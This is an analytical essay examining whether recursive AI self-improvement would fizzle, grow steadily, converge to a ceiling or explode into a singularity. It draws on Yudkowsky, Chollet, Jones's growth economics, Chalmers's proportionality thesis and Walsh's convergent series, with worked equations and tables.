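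Yudkowsky thinks that chip design has an underlying difficulty and that the historical trend shows how fast human engineers worked through it, so faster engineers would progress faster. A mind running a million times as fast as a human one would do a year's thinking in 31 seconds, and he doubts that such minds would still need 18 months for each doubling. He compares his argument to the economist Robert Lucas's criticism of a statistical trade-off between inflation and unemployment. The trade-off held while the US central bank was trying to restrain inflation, but shifted when the bank changed its policy.

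Suppose, then, that researchers run on the computers they design. The first doubling of computing speed takes 18 months. The researchers are then twice as fast, so the next doubling takes nine months and the one after that four and a half, and speed becomes infinite after 36 months. This assumes that they move to faster machines only when a doubling is complete. If they speed up continuously, the singularity comes after 26 months. The continuous version follows the P = e^w curve, with a feedback exponent of 2, and is the same as Bostrom's second case without any human effort.

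Yudkowsky claims only that progress would be much faster than under human engineers, and he doesn't offer 36 months as a forecast. Even the weaker claim depends on how much effort the historical trend required. He reports that Intel put exponentially more researcher-hours and money into each generation of chips, but that computing power doubled faster than the investment did. If investment had doubled every three years and computing power every 18 months, the curve would be P = w^2, which still ends in a singularity. But the data on falling costs that Hoffman cites suggest that effort in such industries grew faster than performance, which would put the exponent a below 1 and make growth fizzle.

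Better chips may also fail to make an AI think faster. The speed at which processors carry out successive steps largely stopped improving in 2004, and most gains since then have come from doing more things at once. An AI project could use these gains to run more researchers, but Yudkowsky himself argues that more researchers are worth less than faster or better ones. He no longer relies on Moore's law, though. He expects better algorithms to matter more, and thinks a self-improving system would spread across existing hardware instead of waiting for new chips.

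### What evolution's record supports

Yudkowsky looks for evidence of the returns on better thinking, as opposed to faster chips, in the evolution of the hominids, the lineage that led to modern humans. Natural selection worked in much the same way throughout, so if every improvement to the brain had been ten times as hard to find as the last, the step from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* should have taken much longer than the step from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*. By his rough dating, the later step took 1.8 million years and the earlier one 3.2 million. He answers the possible objection that these species are arbitrary markers by arguing that brain sizes, tools and campfires also suggest progress at a constant or slightly rising speed.

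Feedback would then turn this into an explosion, because a mind that redesigns itself replaces the steady pressure of selection with its own growing power. However, if progress is linear under constant pressure, reinvesting the output produces only exponential growth. The case for a singularity depends on the upward bend in the record, and Yudkowsky accepts that this bend may have another cause. As hominids came to compete more with their brains, selection for intelligence probably became stronger, which could explain all of the acceleration. His evidence therefore points to a value near 1 for *a*, or steady growth. Such growth could still be very fast, but the fossils don't show its rate.

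Yudkowsky uses the mathematics of mutations to argue against the possibility that much stronger selection hid diminishing returns behind a straight line. In a population of size N, a mutation that raises fitness by a fraction s has a probability of about 2s of spreading to everyone, and needs about 2 ln(N)/s generations to do it. With an advantage of 3 per cent and a population of 100,000, the probability is 6 per cent and the time 768 generations. With an advantage ten times smaller, they would be 0.6 per cent and about 7,700 generations. If the benefits of successive mutations had shrunk much, the brain's evolution would have almost stopped.

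This limits how far returns in fitness could have fallen, but returns in intelligence may have fallen further. If everyone wants the cleverest mate, someone who is only slightly cleverer may have many more children. Yudkowsky concedes that nothing similar would reward an AI for being slightly better at a scientific problem.

Yudkowsky also argues from brain size. Human brains are about four times as large as those of chimpanzees and use about a fifth of the body's energy. Suppose a mutation lets a brain do the same work with less energy. If extra thinking were worth little, the brain should shrink and free that energy for other uses, such as the immune system. Hominid brains grew instead, so better "software" must have made extra brain tissue more valuable. He concludes that better thinking did not require exponentially more hardware, but admits that he can infer very little from this about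 how much intelligence a larger brain adds. The returns may also have levelled off recently, since Neanderthals may have had larger brains than modern humans.

Much of the gap between people and chimpanzees could also come from a threshold that a species crosses only once. Language and writing let knowledge accumulate across many people and generations, and perhaps no later improvement would have a comparable effect. Yudkowsky replies that humans may be barely across this threshold, since AI systems could copy whole skills from one to another. But he adds that going from no accumulation to a little may matter more than going from a little to a lot. He leaves the question open, though he doubts that all the large one-time gains are in the past. Like one of Bostrom's overhangs, a one-time gain leaves the exponent unchanged, so a forecaster would learn little about the long-run curve from evidence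 that humans made one.

Engineers may not face the same difficulties as evolution, either. Yudkowsky argues that they should find improvement easier at every stage, because they can plan ahead and reach designs that evolution almost never finds, such as the freely turning wheel. But their advantage could vary between stages. Engineers might find it very easy to match *Homo erectus*, then find further improvement hardly easier than evolution did. Yudkowsky considers such an uneven advantage possible but very unlikely without specific evidence for it.

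### What chess programs show

There are better measurements from chess. If a chess program stays the same while its computing power grows exponentially, the number of moves it can look ahead grows linearly, and so, roughly, does its Elo rating. Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy (CITP) considers it very plausible that designing machines has similar diminishing returns. In its model, intelligence rises at a rate proportional to its own logarithm, so after time T it has grown to roughly T log T, which is only slightly faster than linear growth. This model is equivalent to the P = ln w curve, but what it calls intelligence is w, the accumulated work. The capability P would rise much more slowly.

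However, the diminishing returns depend partly on the scale. Elo is a logarithmic scale, so if each doubling of computing power adds a fixed number of points, playing strength grows as a power of computing power, with exponent a. If each doubling added 60 points, strength would rise by 41 per cent and a would be 1/2. At 120 points per doubling, strength would also double and a would be 1. Whether the chess results imply logarithmic or power-law returns therefore depends on which scale better represents the ability to improve AI.

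Yudkowsky puts more weight on the progress of chess software. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, had a rating of about 2,700 and performed 11.8 billion operations a second. The later program Deep Rybka 3 reached 3,202 on an ordinary processor that performed 2.4 or 2.8 billion operations a second (the paper gives both figures). It was rated about 500 points higher than Deep Blue, which means odds of 18 to 1 in its favor, with less than a quarter of the computing power. He infers that better algorithms can bring large gains without better hardware, even when there are few programmers compared with chip designers.

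That supports his view that an AI could improve a great deal on the computers it already has. It doesn't establish the returns to programming effort, because the paper doesn't report the hours spent on the programs. There was also no cognitive reinvestment, because getting better at chess didn't help a program write its successor.

### Chollet's objection: science already improves itself

In *The Singularity is not coming* (2012), François Chollet, who created the Keras neural network library, argues that civilization has long been improving its own intelligence without an intelligence explosion. Scientists use the results of science to do more science, but he says progress remains roughly linear, even though the number of scientists seems to have grown tenfold every 50 years during the twentieth century. He doubts that physics advanced more between 1940 and 1990 than in the 50 years before.

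If exponentially growing effort produces linear progress, capability is a logarithm of cumulative work, and an AI on that curve would fizzle. Chollet's model is even more pessimistic. He simulated a field with 100 possible discoveries, each with a random impact and requiring a random amount of effort. Researchers arrived one at a time, each with the same amount of effort available, and made the most valuable set of discoveries they could with it. On average the first researcher achieved 801 points of impact, the second 310 and the third 246. Chollet calls this an exponential decline, but an exponential would fall by the same percentage each time, and these figures fall by 61 per cent and then 21 per cent.

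He then imagines an AI whose discoveries speed up its work, while each discovery adds a fixed proportion less than the last. In continuous form this is the P = 1 - e^(-w) curve, so the AI levels off. Chollet allows that its progress could look exponential at first if enough big discoveries remain. The ceiling follows from his assumption that the total is finite, and he doesn't estimate how high it is.

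Chollet returned to the argument in a 2017 essay, and Yudkowsky answered it passage by passage in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (Machine Intelligence Research Institute, 2017). Yudkowsky broadly agrees that recent science looks linear, but his main reply is that human brains have stayed the same. Scientists can build better instruments, but they can't enlarge their brains, speed them up or copy what they know into a student, whereas an AI might do all three. He imagines researchers who think a thousand times as fast and supposes that, even with delays for experiments, progress might be 50 times as fast.

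Yudkowsky is right that science has lacked part of the feedback loop, but its total effort still grew enormously, and the fact that scientists' brains didn't improve doesn't by itself explain why so many more scientists added so little. One possibility is that people work together badly. They communicate slowly, spend years in training and deal with bureaucracy, and a well-coordinated AI could avoid much of this. The other is that discoveries get harder, in which case an AI will run into the same problem. He favours the first explanation but admits that the sociology of science isn't his field.

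His example of poor teamwork is a 1999 chess match in which Kasparov defeated thousands of people who voted on their moves over the internet. The 2013 paper notes that Kasparov was reading the team's discussions during the game, which weakens the evidence considerably. MIRI's reply uses the match again without this caveat.

Chollet also claims that self-improving systems cannot achieve exponential progress in practice. MIRI's reply cites the exponential growth of world GDP, which is a good answer to the general claim. But GDP does not measure scientific understanding, and its exponential growth is evidence for steady growth, not for an explosion. The reply's other main example is AlphaGo Zero, a program that surpassed all human knowledge of Go after three days of playing against itself. This shows that the best human performance need not be a ceiling. But people designed the program's learning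 method, and playing Go did nothing to improve that method, so AlphaGo Zero is weak evidence about reinvestment.

AI now does some of the work of improving AI. Salvaggio's *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) reports an estimate by the evaluation organization METR that Anthropic's benchmark scores rose as much in a year as they would previously have risen in two. METR attributes about 80 per cent of the acceleration to AI assistance, with substantial uncertainty. This fits Yudkowsky's claim that progress speeds up when the researchers improve, but so far it is also consistent with Chollet's curve, which can rise quickly at first. Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* makes a newer version of Chollet's objection. It accepts that models are becoming central to their own development but predicts that friction will keep progress closer to linear than exponential.

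### One curve may not serve for every range

Each curve in the table has the same form at every level of capability, but real returns could be low for a system much weaker than its programmers, high near human level and low again far above it. Yudkowsky thinks no single law covers chess, chips and evolution, and he expects returns to differ below human level. In his view, a weak AI gets stuck unless people improve it, much as a mouse could not redesign mice. A system past some threshold can keep improving itself without that help, and he expects few systems to stay near the threshold for long.

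A change in the other direction would threaten his argument. Suppose capability P equals w^2 until it reaches 100, then rises only as the square root of w. Starting from 1, the system reaches 100 in less than 11 months, about five weeks before the singularity that P = w^2 would have produced. From there it gains a constant 500 units a year, passing 1,000 2.7 years after the start and 10,000 after almost 21.

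Yudkowsky replies that there is no known reason for improvement to become much harder just above human level, and that human thinking is far from optimal. People can't reliably multiply two three-digit numbers in their heads, for example. This is a reasonable argument against a barrier exactly at human level. But the singularity would also be prevented if improvement became much harder at a hundred times human level, and his evidence from hominids doesn't cover that range because it ends with *Homo sapiens*.

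Measurements of current AI research can constrain the curve only near the present level. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* finds that AI software is likely improving faster than the research effort behind it is growing. That would put *a* above 1 today, but the system in the last example also had *a* above 1 until five weeks before its singularity was due.

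## The case for steady growth, and how finely it must be tuned

In the power law dA/dt = kA^p, growth is steady only if p is exactly 1. If p is lower, the growth rate falls towards zero, and if p is higher, A becomes infinite in finite time, which is called a singularity. Economists call such a result a knife-edge, because it holds at only one value of a parameter. Unless something pushes p towards 1, a self-improving system seems very unlikely to grow at a steady rate. Yet computer chips and whole economies have grown at nearly steady rates for decades. Defenders of steady growth need to explain how that happened and why it would continue once AI does the research.

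### How sharp the edge is

The table follows the growth rates of three systems that all start at 100 per cent a year.

| Exponent p | After 10 years | After 50 years | After 90 years | Course |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 91% | 67% | 53% | fizzling |
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 100% | steady growth |
| 1.01 | 111% | 200% | 1,000% | singularity after 100 years |

The three systems have very different long-run outcomes, but they take a long time to diverge. After ten years they have improved about 14,000-fold, 22,000-fold and 38,000-fold, and a forecaster would probably call all three exponential. Slower systems take even longer to diverge. With p = 1.01, an economy that now grows at 2 per cent a year would reach its singularity in 5,000 years.

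How close p must be to 1 for roughly steady growth depends on how far capability can rise. When capability rises by some factor, the growth rate is multiplied by that factor to the power p - 1. Over a millionfold improvement, the growth rate doubles if p is 1.05 and halves if p is 0.95. If something else stopped growth at a million times the present level, any exponent between 0.95 and 1.05 would give roughly steady growth up to that point.

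### Yudkowsky's keyhole

In *Recursive Self-Improvement*, a blog post of 1 December 2008, Yudkowsky argued that a process good at improving other processes should either stall or take off when applied to itself. He thought such a process was extremely unlikely to progress at anything like a human pace.

Yudkowsky extends his argument from the hominids. Steady natural selection improved brains, and brains that stayed much the same then improved knowledge and technology exponentially, or slightly faster. An AI that rewrites its own thinking algorithms would use that knowledge to improve the intelligence that produces it. He argued that progress would stay gentle only if diminishing returns cancelled this feedback almost exactly, which he compared to flying through a keyhole.

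He gave two examples of stalling. An optimizing compiler, a program that makes other programs run faster, might become 50 per cent faster when run on its own code, but running it again would bring no further improvement. EURISKO, an AI program by Douglas Lenat, could modify the rules it used to find new rules. It improved them for a while and then stalled.

In a second post the next day, Yudkowsky declined to calculate the course of a takeoff, because sudden insights and bottlenecks would make any calculation unreliable. A reader objected that someone who can't calculate the course can't know that a gentle takeoff is unlikely. Yudkowsky answered that astronomers can estimate how small a region the asteroid Apophis must pass through to hit Earth without predicting exactly where it will go. That distinction is fair, but astronomers know roughly which paths are possible, and Yudkowsky had no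 comparable knowledge of the possible growth laws.

Yudkowsky's keyhole is also about speed, which the exponent doesn't determine. He illustrates feedback with a bond whose owner spends the interest on more bonds, so the owner's wealth grows exponentially. Another reader pointed out that the interest rate can take any value, with no line between slow and fast. Yudkowsky restated his claim as a prediction that AI would be either too slow to get anywhere or too fast for people to follow. An AI that doubled its capability every hour would fit that prediction, even though its growth would be steady.

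The knife-edge condition makes an exactly constant growth rate improbable, but it gives no reason to doubt that growth could proceed at a human pace. There is some reason to expect a human pace at first, since people do most of the work on the earliest self-improving systems.

### The same edge in economics

Economists encountered the knife-edge when they tried to explain economic growth. In 1990 Paul Romer published a model in which the growth rate of knowledge is proportional to the number of researchers. With a fixed number of researchers, this is the power law with p = 1. Other leading models of the early 1990s made the same assumption, which implies that permanently doubling the number of researchers in an economy permanently doubles its growth rate.

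In *Time Series Tests of Endogenous Growth Models* (1995), the economist Charles Jones rejected many of these models because US growth rates show no large lasting changes. He pointed out that the number of scientists and engineers in research had grown exponentially, so the models predicted an enormous acceleration. To show how steady growth had been, he fitted a straight line to the logarithm of US income per head from 1880 to 1929 and extended it to 1987. The forecast was only about 5 per cent off.

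Jones later argued in *Growth and Ideas* (2004) that every model of steady growth needs a knife-edge condition, which is that some quantity X must grow at a speed exactly proportional to X. The models differ in what X stands for. He proposes testing the condition by asking whether doubling X, with everyone's behavior unchanged, should make X grow twice as fast.

- For physical capital, such as machines and buildings, the natural exponent is about 1/3, capital's share of income.
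- For skills, ten hours of study a week might add about the same amount to a person's abilities whether or not that person is already skilled, so the exponent would be near 0.
- For ideas, he finds little evidence or intuition in favor of 1. Existing ideas may help researchers find new ones, but the easiest discoveries may also be gone.
- For population, twice as many people with the same family habits have twice as many children, so an exponent of 1 is natural.

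Jones concludes that population is the least objectionable place for the knife-edge condition. Horii (2023), in *Non-Exponential Growth Theory*, agrees that the usual models have a problem, because they require knowledge to spill over between firms to an exact degree that micro-level studies haven't confirmed. He looks for a way to explain stable growth figures without that requirement.

### Growth carried by rising inputs

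Jones repaired Romer's model in a companion paper, *R & D-Based Models of Economic Growth* (1995). With research effort written L, the standard equation is

dA/dt = δL^λ A^(1-β)

where δ is a constant. The exponent λ measures how much simultaneous extra effort speeds progress. It is 1 if twice as many researchers make twice as much progress, and lower if they duplicate one another's work. β measures how fast ideas get harder to find. With β = 0, a fixed team always adds the same percentage to A, as Romer assumed. With β = 1 it always adds the same amount, and with β = 2 the amount halves whenever A doubles.

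Dividing by A gives the growth rate:

g = δL^λ / A^β

Suppose research effort grows at a constant rate n. The top of the fraction then grows at λn and the bottom at βg. If g is high, the bottom grows faster than the top, which brings g down. If g is low, the top grows faster and g rises. The growth rate therefore settles where the two are equal:

g = (λ/β) × n

The ratio λ/β, called the returns to research effort, is the number of times capability doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. If λ/β is 0.5 and research effort grows by 4 per cent a year, capability ends up growing by 2 per cent a year.

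Growth moves towards this rate whether it starts above or below it. With λ = 1 and β = 2, growth that starts at 4 per cent a year falls to 2.5 per cent after 25 years and 2.1 per cent after 50. Growth that starts at 1 per cent rises to 1.5 and then 1.8 per cent over the same periods. Neither λ nor β has to take an exact value, since any positive β leads to some steady rate. The knife-edge condition now applies to the growth of research effort, which a growing population can supply. If research effort stopped growing, economic growth would die away, falling from 2 per cent to 1 per cent within 25 years in this example.

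*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) looked for this pattern in industries, products and individual firms by splitting growth into the effective number of researchers and the productivity of each one. In every case, research effort was rising substantially and productivity was falling sharply. Chip density kept doubling about every two years, as Moore's law predicts, because rapid growth in the number of researchers made up for their falling productivity. By the time of the study, each doubling took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s.

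The same figures imply surprisingly high returns to research. Doubling every two years for about 45 years gives about 22 doublings of density, while the 18-fold rise in researchers is just over four doublings of effort. If chips were near their settled growth rate, λ/β was about 5. The industry cost data that Hoffman cites point towards much lower returns, but they use production as a proxy for effort, whereas Bloom and colleagues count researchers. Density may also overstate progress, since a chip with twice as many transistors may not do twice as much useful work. So "ideas are getting harder to find" means only that β is above zero, and returns can still be high.

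Cunningham and colleagues put the elasticity of progress with respect to existing technology well below 1 in traditional industries, from agriculture to semiconductors. Steady growth in those industries therefore requires ever more research effort, which a fixed research team can't supply.

Even the steadiness of US growth may be partly luck. Jones attributes only about 20 per cent of growth since the Second World War to population growth in the countries that produce new ideas. He attributes the other 80 per cent to people spending longer in education and a rising share of the workforce doing research, neither of which can rise for ever. Jones compares this to an economy that invests a larger share of its income every year, which can grow for a while at a constant rate well above the one it could sustain. A century of steady growth can therefore come from several temporary changes that happened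 to add up smoothly.

### A limit on the growth rate

If research is automated, the assumption behind Jones's explanation no longer holds. Dalgaard and Kreiner (2003) remark that for practical purposes this kind of growth depends entirely on population, because it is hard to think of anything else that can keep increasing but that people cannot produce. People can, however, produce AI systems that do research. When better AI adds to research effort, L depends on A. This raises the feedback exponent, and there is again no obvious reason for it to equal 1.

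Steady growth is still possible, and it doesn't require p = 1 if the growth rate has an upper limit. For example, a system might start by growing at 50 per cent a year and be limited to 500 per cent a year, at which point it would double about every seven weeks.

| Exponent p | Singularity without the limit | Time at which growth hits the limit | Capability then (start = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | after 20 years | 18 years | 10 billion |
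| 1.5 | after 4 years | 3.6 years | 100 |
| 2 | after 2 years | 1.8 years | 10 |

From then on, all three systems grow steadily at 500 per cent a year. With a limit of this kind, any exponent above 1 eventually produces steady growth, so the exponent no longer has to be exactly 1. If it is below 1, the growth rate still falls over time.

This is the strongest case for steady growth after automation. It matches the fast, constant growth that Ord finds plausible once rounds of improvement cannot get any shorter. A minimum time per round limits the growth rate only if the factor by which one round can multiply capability is also limited. Ord thinks each round might improve the system by a fixed proportion. If each round added a fixed amount instead, capability would eventually rise linearly.

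But the limit on the growth rate could be very high. At 500 per cent a year, compounded continuously, capability multiplies by about 150 every year, which most people would call an explosion. Someone who expects AI to go on improving at roughly today's pace must assume that the limit is close to today's growth rate, and nothing in the mathematics implies that it is.

### The odds on an exponent of 1

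The knife-edge argument treats p as a random draw from a smooth distribution, so the chance that p is exactly 1 is zero. The chance that p is close to 1 depends on the distribution. If p were equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 2, it would have a 5 per cent chance of lying between 0.95 and 1.05. Within that range, a millionfold improvement at most doubles or halves the growth rate. If evidence had narrowed p to a bell curve centred on 1 with a standard deviation of 0.1, the chance of lying in the same range would be 38 per cent.

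The spread also need not be smooth. Births are proportional to population, and interest to savings, for reasons other than luck. Showing a similar reason in AI research would answer the argument. Jones looked for one in the production of ideas and didn't find it.

In *Beyond the Linearity Critique*, Growiec objects to rejecting particular models because they need a knife-edge condition. Steady exponential growth always requires one, so an economist who rejects one model for this reason would have to reject every other model of steady growth too. In a later paper, *Knife-edge conditions in the modeling of long-run growth regularities* (2010), he extends the result to any exact growth pattern, including the logistic curve, which levels off at a ceiling. Biologists still use logistic curves because a population can follow one closely enough for their purposes. Similarly, steady growth in AI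 almost certainly won't be exact forever, but it could still be a good approximation over the range that matters.

Ord attacks a different part of the premise, the power law itself. He argues that the choice of this form does most of the work in making the middle ground look so thin. Suppose A is the number of AI researchers, and each one's contribution is proportional to the logarithm of their total number, because they learn a little from one another. Then

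dA/dt = kA log A

As A rises from 10 to a million, the growth rate rises sixfold, compared with about 316-fold if p were 1.5. Capability outgrows every exponential in the sixfold case, but it never reaches a singularity. Ord gives another example in which growth is 10 per cent in one month, 20 per cent in the next, then 30 per cent, and so on. If this continued, capability would rise about 1,300-fold in a year and three-trillion-fold in two, again without a singularity.

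Jones describes an earlier economic model of this sort, by Ronald Lee from 1988, in which the growth rate of ideas is proportional to the logarithm of population and better ideas let the population grow. Income per head then rises as a double exponential, meaning that its logarithm grows exponentially. But the model uses logarithms partly because they make it solvable by hand, so it is weak evidence that real growth takes this form. Ord himself thinks the zone is narrow in equations like these, because a little duplicated work or a gradual rise in difficulty could push a system out of it.

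Ord's reply rebuts the claim that growth must either fizzle or reach a singularity. It gives much less support to steady growth, because the growth rate still rises without limit in all of his intermediate cases. Jones makes a point in passing that helps defenders of steady growth more, which is that proportionality has to hold only in the long run. For example, in Bostrom's case with constant recalcitrance, growth becomes steady only once the system contributes far more to its own improvement than its helpers do.

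### What a steady past implies

As with Bostrom's 18-month doubling, the implications of a steady exponential for automation depend on whether research effort was constant or growing. Bloom and colleagues' findings suggest it was growing. If they are right, past growth rates are evidence about λ/β, and forecasters cannot simply extend the trend once research effort no longer depends on the number of people.

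Some people reply that Moore's law was already recursive, since chip engineers use computers. To gauge how much this mattered, Yudkowsky asks in *Sustained Strong Recursion* how much later Intel's next generation of chips would arrive if its engineers had to work with computers from 1998. He also asks how much sooner it would arrive if they had computers from 2018 in sealed boxes, which they could use but not copy. He says he can't answer, as he doesn't work at Intel. But these are the right questions, because they separate the effect of better tools from the effect of more engineers and more money.

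Growth was also far from steady before the modern period. In Jones's account, a small, poor population might have needed 1,000 years to find an important new idea. The idea raised incomes, people had more surviving children, and the larger population found the next idea sooner, perhaps in 800 years. Growth accelerated as this cycle repeated. Birth rates then fell as people became richer, and growth in income per head levelled off.

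The steady growth of the twentieth century therefore came when new ideas had largely stopped producing more researchers. With AI systems that can do research, new ideas would again produce more researchers, and much faster than births could. That makes the earlier centuries of accelerating growth a better precedent for automated research than the twentieth. Acceleration is still not guaranteed. In Jones's account, the cycle sped up only because the returns to new ideas were large enough to outweigh a fixed supply of land.

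## The case for convergence: gains that add up to a bounded total

In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers identified a premise that would rule out convergence to a ceiling. Much of the later argument is about whether it is true.

### The proportionality thesis

Good's argument leaves open how much better each machine would be than its designer. Chalmers addresses this with his proportionality thesis, which holds that increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the ability to design intelligent systems. If people score 100 and can design a machine that scores 110, that machine is 1.1 times as intelligent as they are, so it can design one that scores at least 121. Every generation is then at least 10 per cent better than the last.

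The thesis doesn't have to hold forever, because Chalmers only wants to show that AI would end up far above human level. At 10 per cent growth a generation, a hundredfold increase takes 49 generations. He also doesn't need a single quantity called intelligence. The argument works with any ability, such as programming, that helps to create more of itself, provided that the abilities people care about rise along with it.

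Chalmers also describes how the thesis could fail. Intelligence might have an upper limit, or more intelligent systems might not be better designers. Returns might also diminish, so that a 10 per cent increase leads to a 5 per cent increase in the next generation, then 2.5 per cent, and so on. In that case the total improvement is only about 21 per cent, even after infinitely many generations.

He thinks diminishing returns may be the most serious of these obstacles, but still finds the thesis plausible. His evidence is that small differences in design ability seem to produce large differences in what people design. Alan Turing, for example, designed a computer, while an average person would have designed nothing of importance.

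The philosopher David Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, replies that this is one observation from the beginning of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available. It can't show that returns stay high through a long process of self-improvement. The example also conflates intelligence with design ability. Many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was without being able to design a computer, and Turing's machines couldn't design anything. These objections leave Chalmers with little evidence for the thesis.

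Even so, rejecting the proportionality thesis doesn't show that there is a ceiling. Scores that keep rising by 10, from 110 to 120 to 130 and so on, violate the thesis because the percentage gain falls each time, but they rise without limit. Thorstad claims only that growth will slow. Convergence requires the gains to shrink fast enough that their total stays bounded.

### How fast the gains must shrink

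Suppose the first gain is g and each later gain is q times the one before, with q between 0 and 1. Call the total S. Everything after the first gain is a copy of the whole series multiplied by q, so S = g + qS, which gives

S = g/(1 - q)

With a first gain of 10 points and q = 0.5, the total is 20 points. With q = 0.9, it is 100.

The computer scientist Toby Walsh (2016), in *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, uses this kind of series to show that a system can improve forever and still stay below a fixed limit. If each generation improves by half the last change, he writes, the system will never get beyond doubling its intelligence. The limit is double only if the first gain is half the starting level. For a system that starts at 100, the limit is 200 if the first gain is 50, 120 if it is 10, and 300 if it is 100.

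Gains can also shrink toward zero and still have an infinite total. If the nth gain is 1/n, the gains are 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on. The third and fourth add up to more than 1/2, and so do the next four, the next eight and the next sixteen. The total therefore eventually passes any number, though it takes 12,367 gains to pass 10 and about 272 million to pass 20.

Percentage gains multiply instead of adding. If the gains are a, b, c and so on, written as fractions, capability grows by the factor

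(1 + a)(1 + b)(1 + c)...

Multiplying out (1 + a)(1 + b)(1 + c)... gives at least 1 + a + b + c + ..., so capability has no limit if the gains have an infinite sum. Since 1 + x is never more than e^x, the product is also never more than e raised to the sum of the gains. Capability is therefore bounded exactly when the gains have a finite sum. For example, gains of 10 per cent, then 9, then 8.1 and so on add up to 100 per cent, so the total factor is between 2 and about 2.72. Its actual value is about 2.65.

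The table follows six systems that start at 100 and gain 10 in the first round.

| Gains | After 3 rounds | After 10 rounds | After 1,000 rounds | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 5, 2.5 points ... | 117.5 | 120 | 120 | 120 |
| 10, 5, 3.3 points ... | 118.3 | 129 | 175 | none |
| 10, 9, 8.1 points ... | 127.1 | 165 | 200 | 200 |
| 10, 5, 2.5 per cent ... | 118.4 | 121 | 121 | 121 |
| 10, 5, 3.3 per cent ... | 119.4 | 133 | 210 | none |
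| 10, 9, 8.1 per cent ... | 129.6 | 188 | 265 | 265 |

In the rows without a limit, the nth gain is 10/n. After three rounds, the first two systems are less than a point apart, although the first has almost finished improving and the second will keep improving without limit. A system without a limit can still do worse in practice. The second system takes 12,367 rounds to reach 200, while the third gets within one point of 200 in 44.

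A slight change in how quickly the gains shrink can determine whether their total is finite. If the nth gain is 10/n points, the total grows without limit, but if it is 10/n^1.01, the total stays below 1,006 points. After 12,367 rounds, the two systems would stand at 200 and about 196, so nobody could tell from such a record whether there was a ceiling.

Gains that shrink by a fixed factor have another description. With q = 0.9 and a first gain of 10 points, the system starts 100 points below its ceiling and covers a tenth of the distance. It then has 90 points left and gains 9, then 81 left and gains 8.1. In general, the distance still to go is always the next gain divided by 1 - q, so each gain is the fixed share 1 - q of that distance. The continuous version is

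dA/dt = s(C - A)

where C is the ceiling and s is the share of the remaining distance covered per year.

Assuming that gains shrink by a constant factor therefore means assuming a ceiling. Walsh's halving gains show that convergence is possible, but they aren't evidence that it will happen.

### The evidence that improvement gets harder

Walsh bases his expectation on the history of AI. Researchers have often found easy improvements at first and then run into great difficulty, which he thinks helps explain the pioneers' excessive optimism. Machine-learning algorithms often reach a level of performance on a task that no amount of tuning can raise. He also cites the "complexity brake" proposed by Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen, who argued that each advance in understanding the mind requires more specialized knowledge and more complicated theories. If the problems get harder fast enough, even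 exponentially improving systems might make little progress.

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist and one of Walsh's opponents, shares part of this view. His reply to Walsh, *The Singularity May Be Near* (2017), quotes his own expectation that diminishing returns set in quickly and that valuable changes follow a bell curve. The area under a bell curve is finite, so if its height represents the speed of improvement, the total improvement is bounded. But a system that followed this curve would speed up before it slowed down, and a forecaster who saw only the first half might expect an explosion.

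Walsh's other main objection is that being good at a task differs from being good at improving one's ability to do it. In 2016 he pointed out that better speech recognition had not improved the algorithms behind it, and that people had made every improvement to those algorithms. This objection is now dated because AI systems do a growing share of AI research work at companies such as Anthropic, but it still applies to abilities that play no part in that work.

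Thorstad draws his evidence from other fields. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of research spending, adjusted for inflation, produced more than 40 drugs approved by the US regulator. By the 2000s, the same amount produced less than one. Between 1971 and 1991, rich countries increased their spending on agricultural research by over 60 per cent, while growth in crop yields fell by 15 per cent, so each dollar bought roughly half as much growth. Thorstad argues that AI researchers would face the same decline, because the difficulty lies in the problem regardless of who works on it.

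He is probably right about that, but the decline doesn't show that the total is bounded. Yields kept growing, and pharmaceutical companies kept finding drugs. A forecaster would also need to know how much harder each discovery makes the next one, which figures for research spending by decade don't measure directly. In Bloom and colleagues' data on chips, research productivity fell sharply even though the implied returns to research were high.

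Thorstad also argues that intelligence rises much more slowly than the hardware behind it. The best circuits went from 3,500 transistors in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022, and he doubts that anyone would call computers 33 million times more intelligent. He cites research by Thompson and colleagues on chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil reservoir modelling, where exponential increases in computing power brought only linear gains. For chess and Go, the gains are measured in Elo points, so a linear gain means that playing strength rose exponentially. Linear growth has no upper limit in the other fields either, so this evidence counts against a singularity more than it supports a ceiling.

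### Why diminishing returns alone cannot make a ceiling

The power law dA/dt = kA^p has no ceiling for any exponent. The same is true of a much larger class of equations. Suppose that

dA/dt = f(A)

where f is continuous, meaning that it has no sudden jumps, and is above zero at every level of capability from the starting point A0 upwards. Then A passes every level.

To prove this, suppose that A never gets past some level M, so it stays between A0 and M forever. Since f is continuous, it has a lowest value m on the interval from A0 to M, endpoints included, and m is above zero because f is positive throughout the interval. The system therefore improves by at least m units a year and reaches M within (M - A0)/m years. Its speed at M is still above zero, so it goes past M. This contradicts the assumption, so there is no such level.

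The function f(A) = e^(-A) gives severely diminishing returns, since each additional unit of capability divides the speed of improvement by about 2.7. If the system starts at A = 0, its lowest speed on the way to 10 is about 0.000045 units a year, so by the proof it must reach 10 within about 220,000 years. The exact solution, A = ln(1 + t), reaches 10 after about 22,000 years.

Ord calls the requirement that f stay above zero the positivity condition. The proof also needs f to be continuous. Suppose the speed f is 1 - A while capability A is below 1, and jumps to 1 at A = 1. The speed is always positive, but a system that starts at A = 0 never reaches 1, because its speed falls towards zero as A approaches 1.

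The proof also assumes that the speed of improvement depends only on capability. If a company halved its research effort every year regardless of results, its total effort would be finite, and in most models the total improvement would be too. The company's budget would then set the ceiling. If effort continues, a forecaster who expects convergence has to name something that reduces the speed of improvement to zero.

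### What could bring improvement to a stop

Ord lists several candidates, at very different heights:

- **Intelligence itself.** Even a perfect reasoner would have to run experiments to learn about the world, and might be unable to predict chaotic systems. Walsh adds that some problems are undecidable, meaning that no ordinary computer program can solve every case, however fast it runs.
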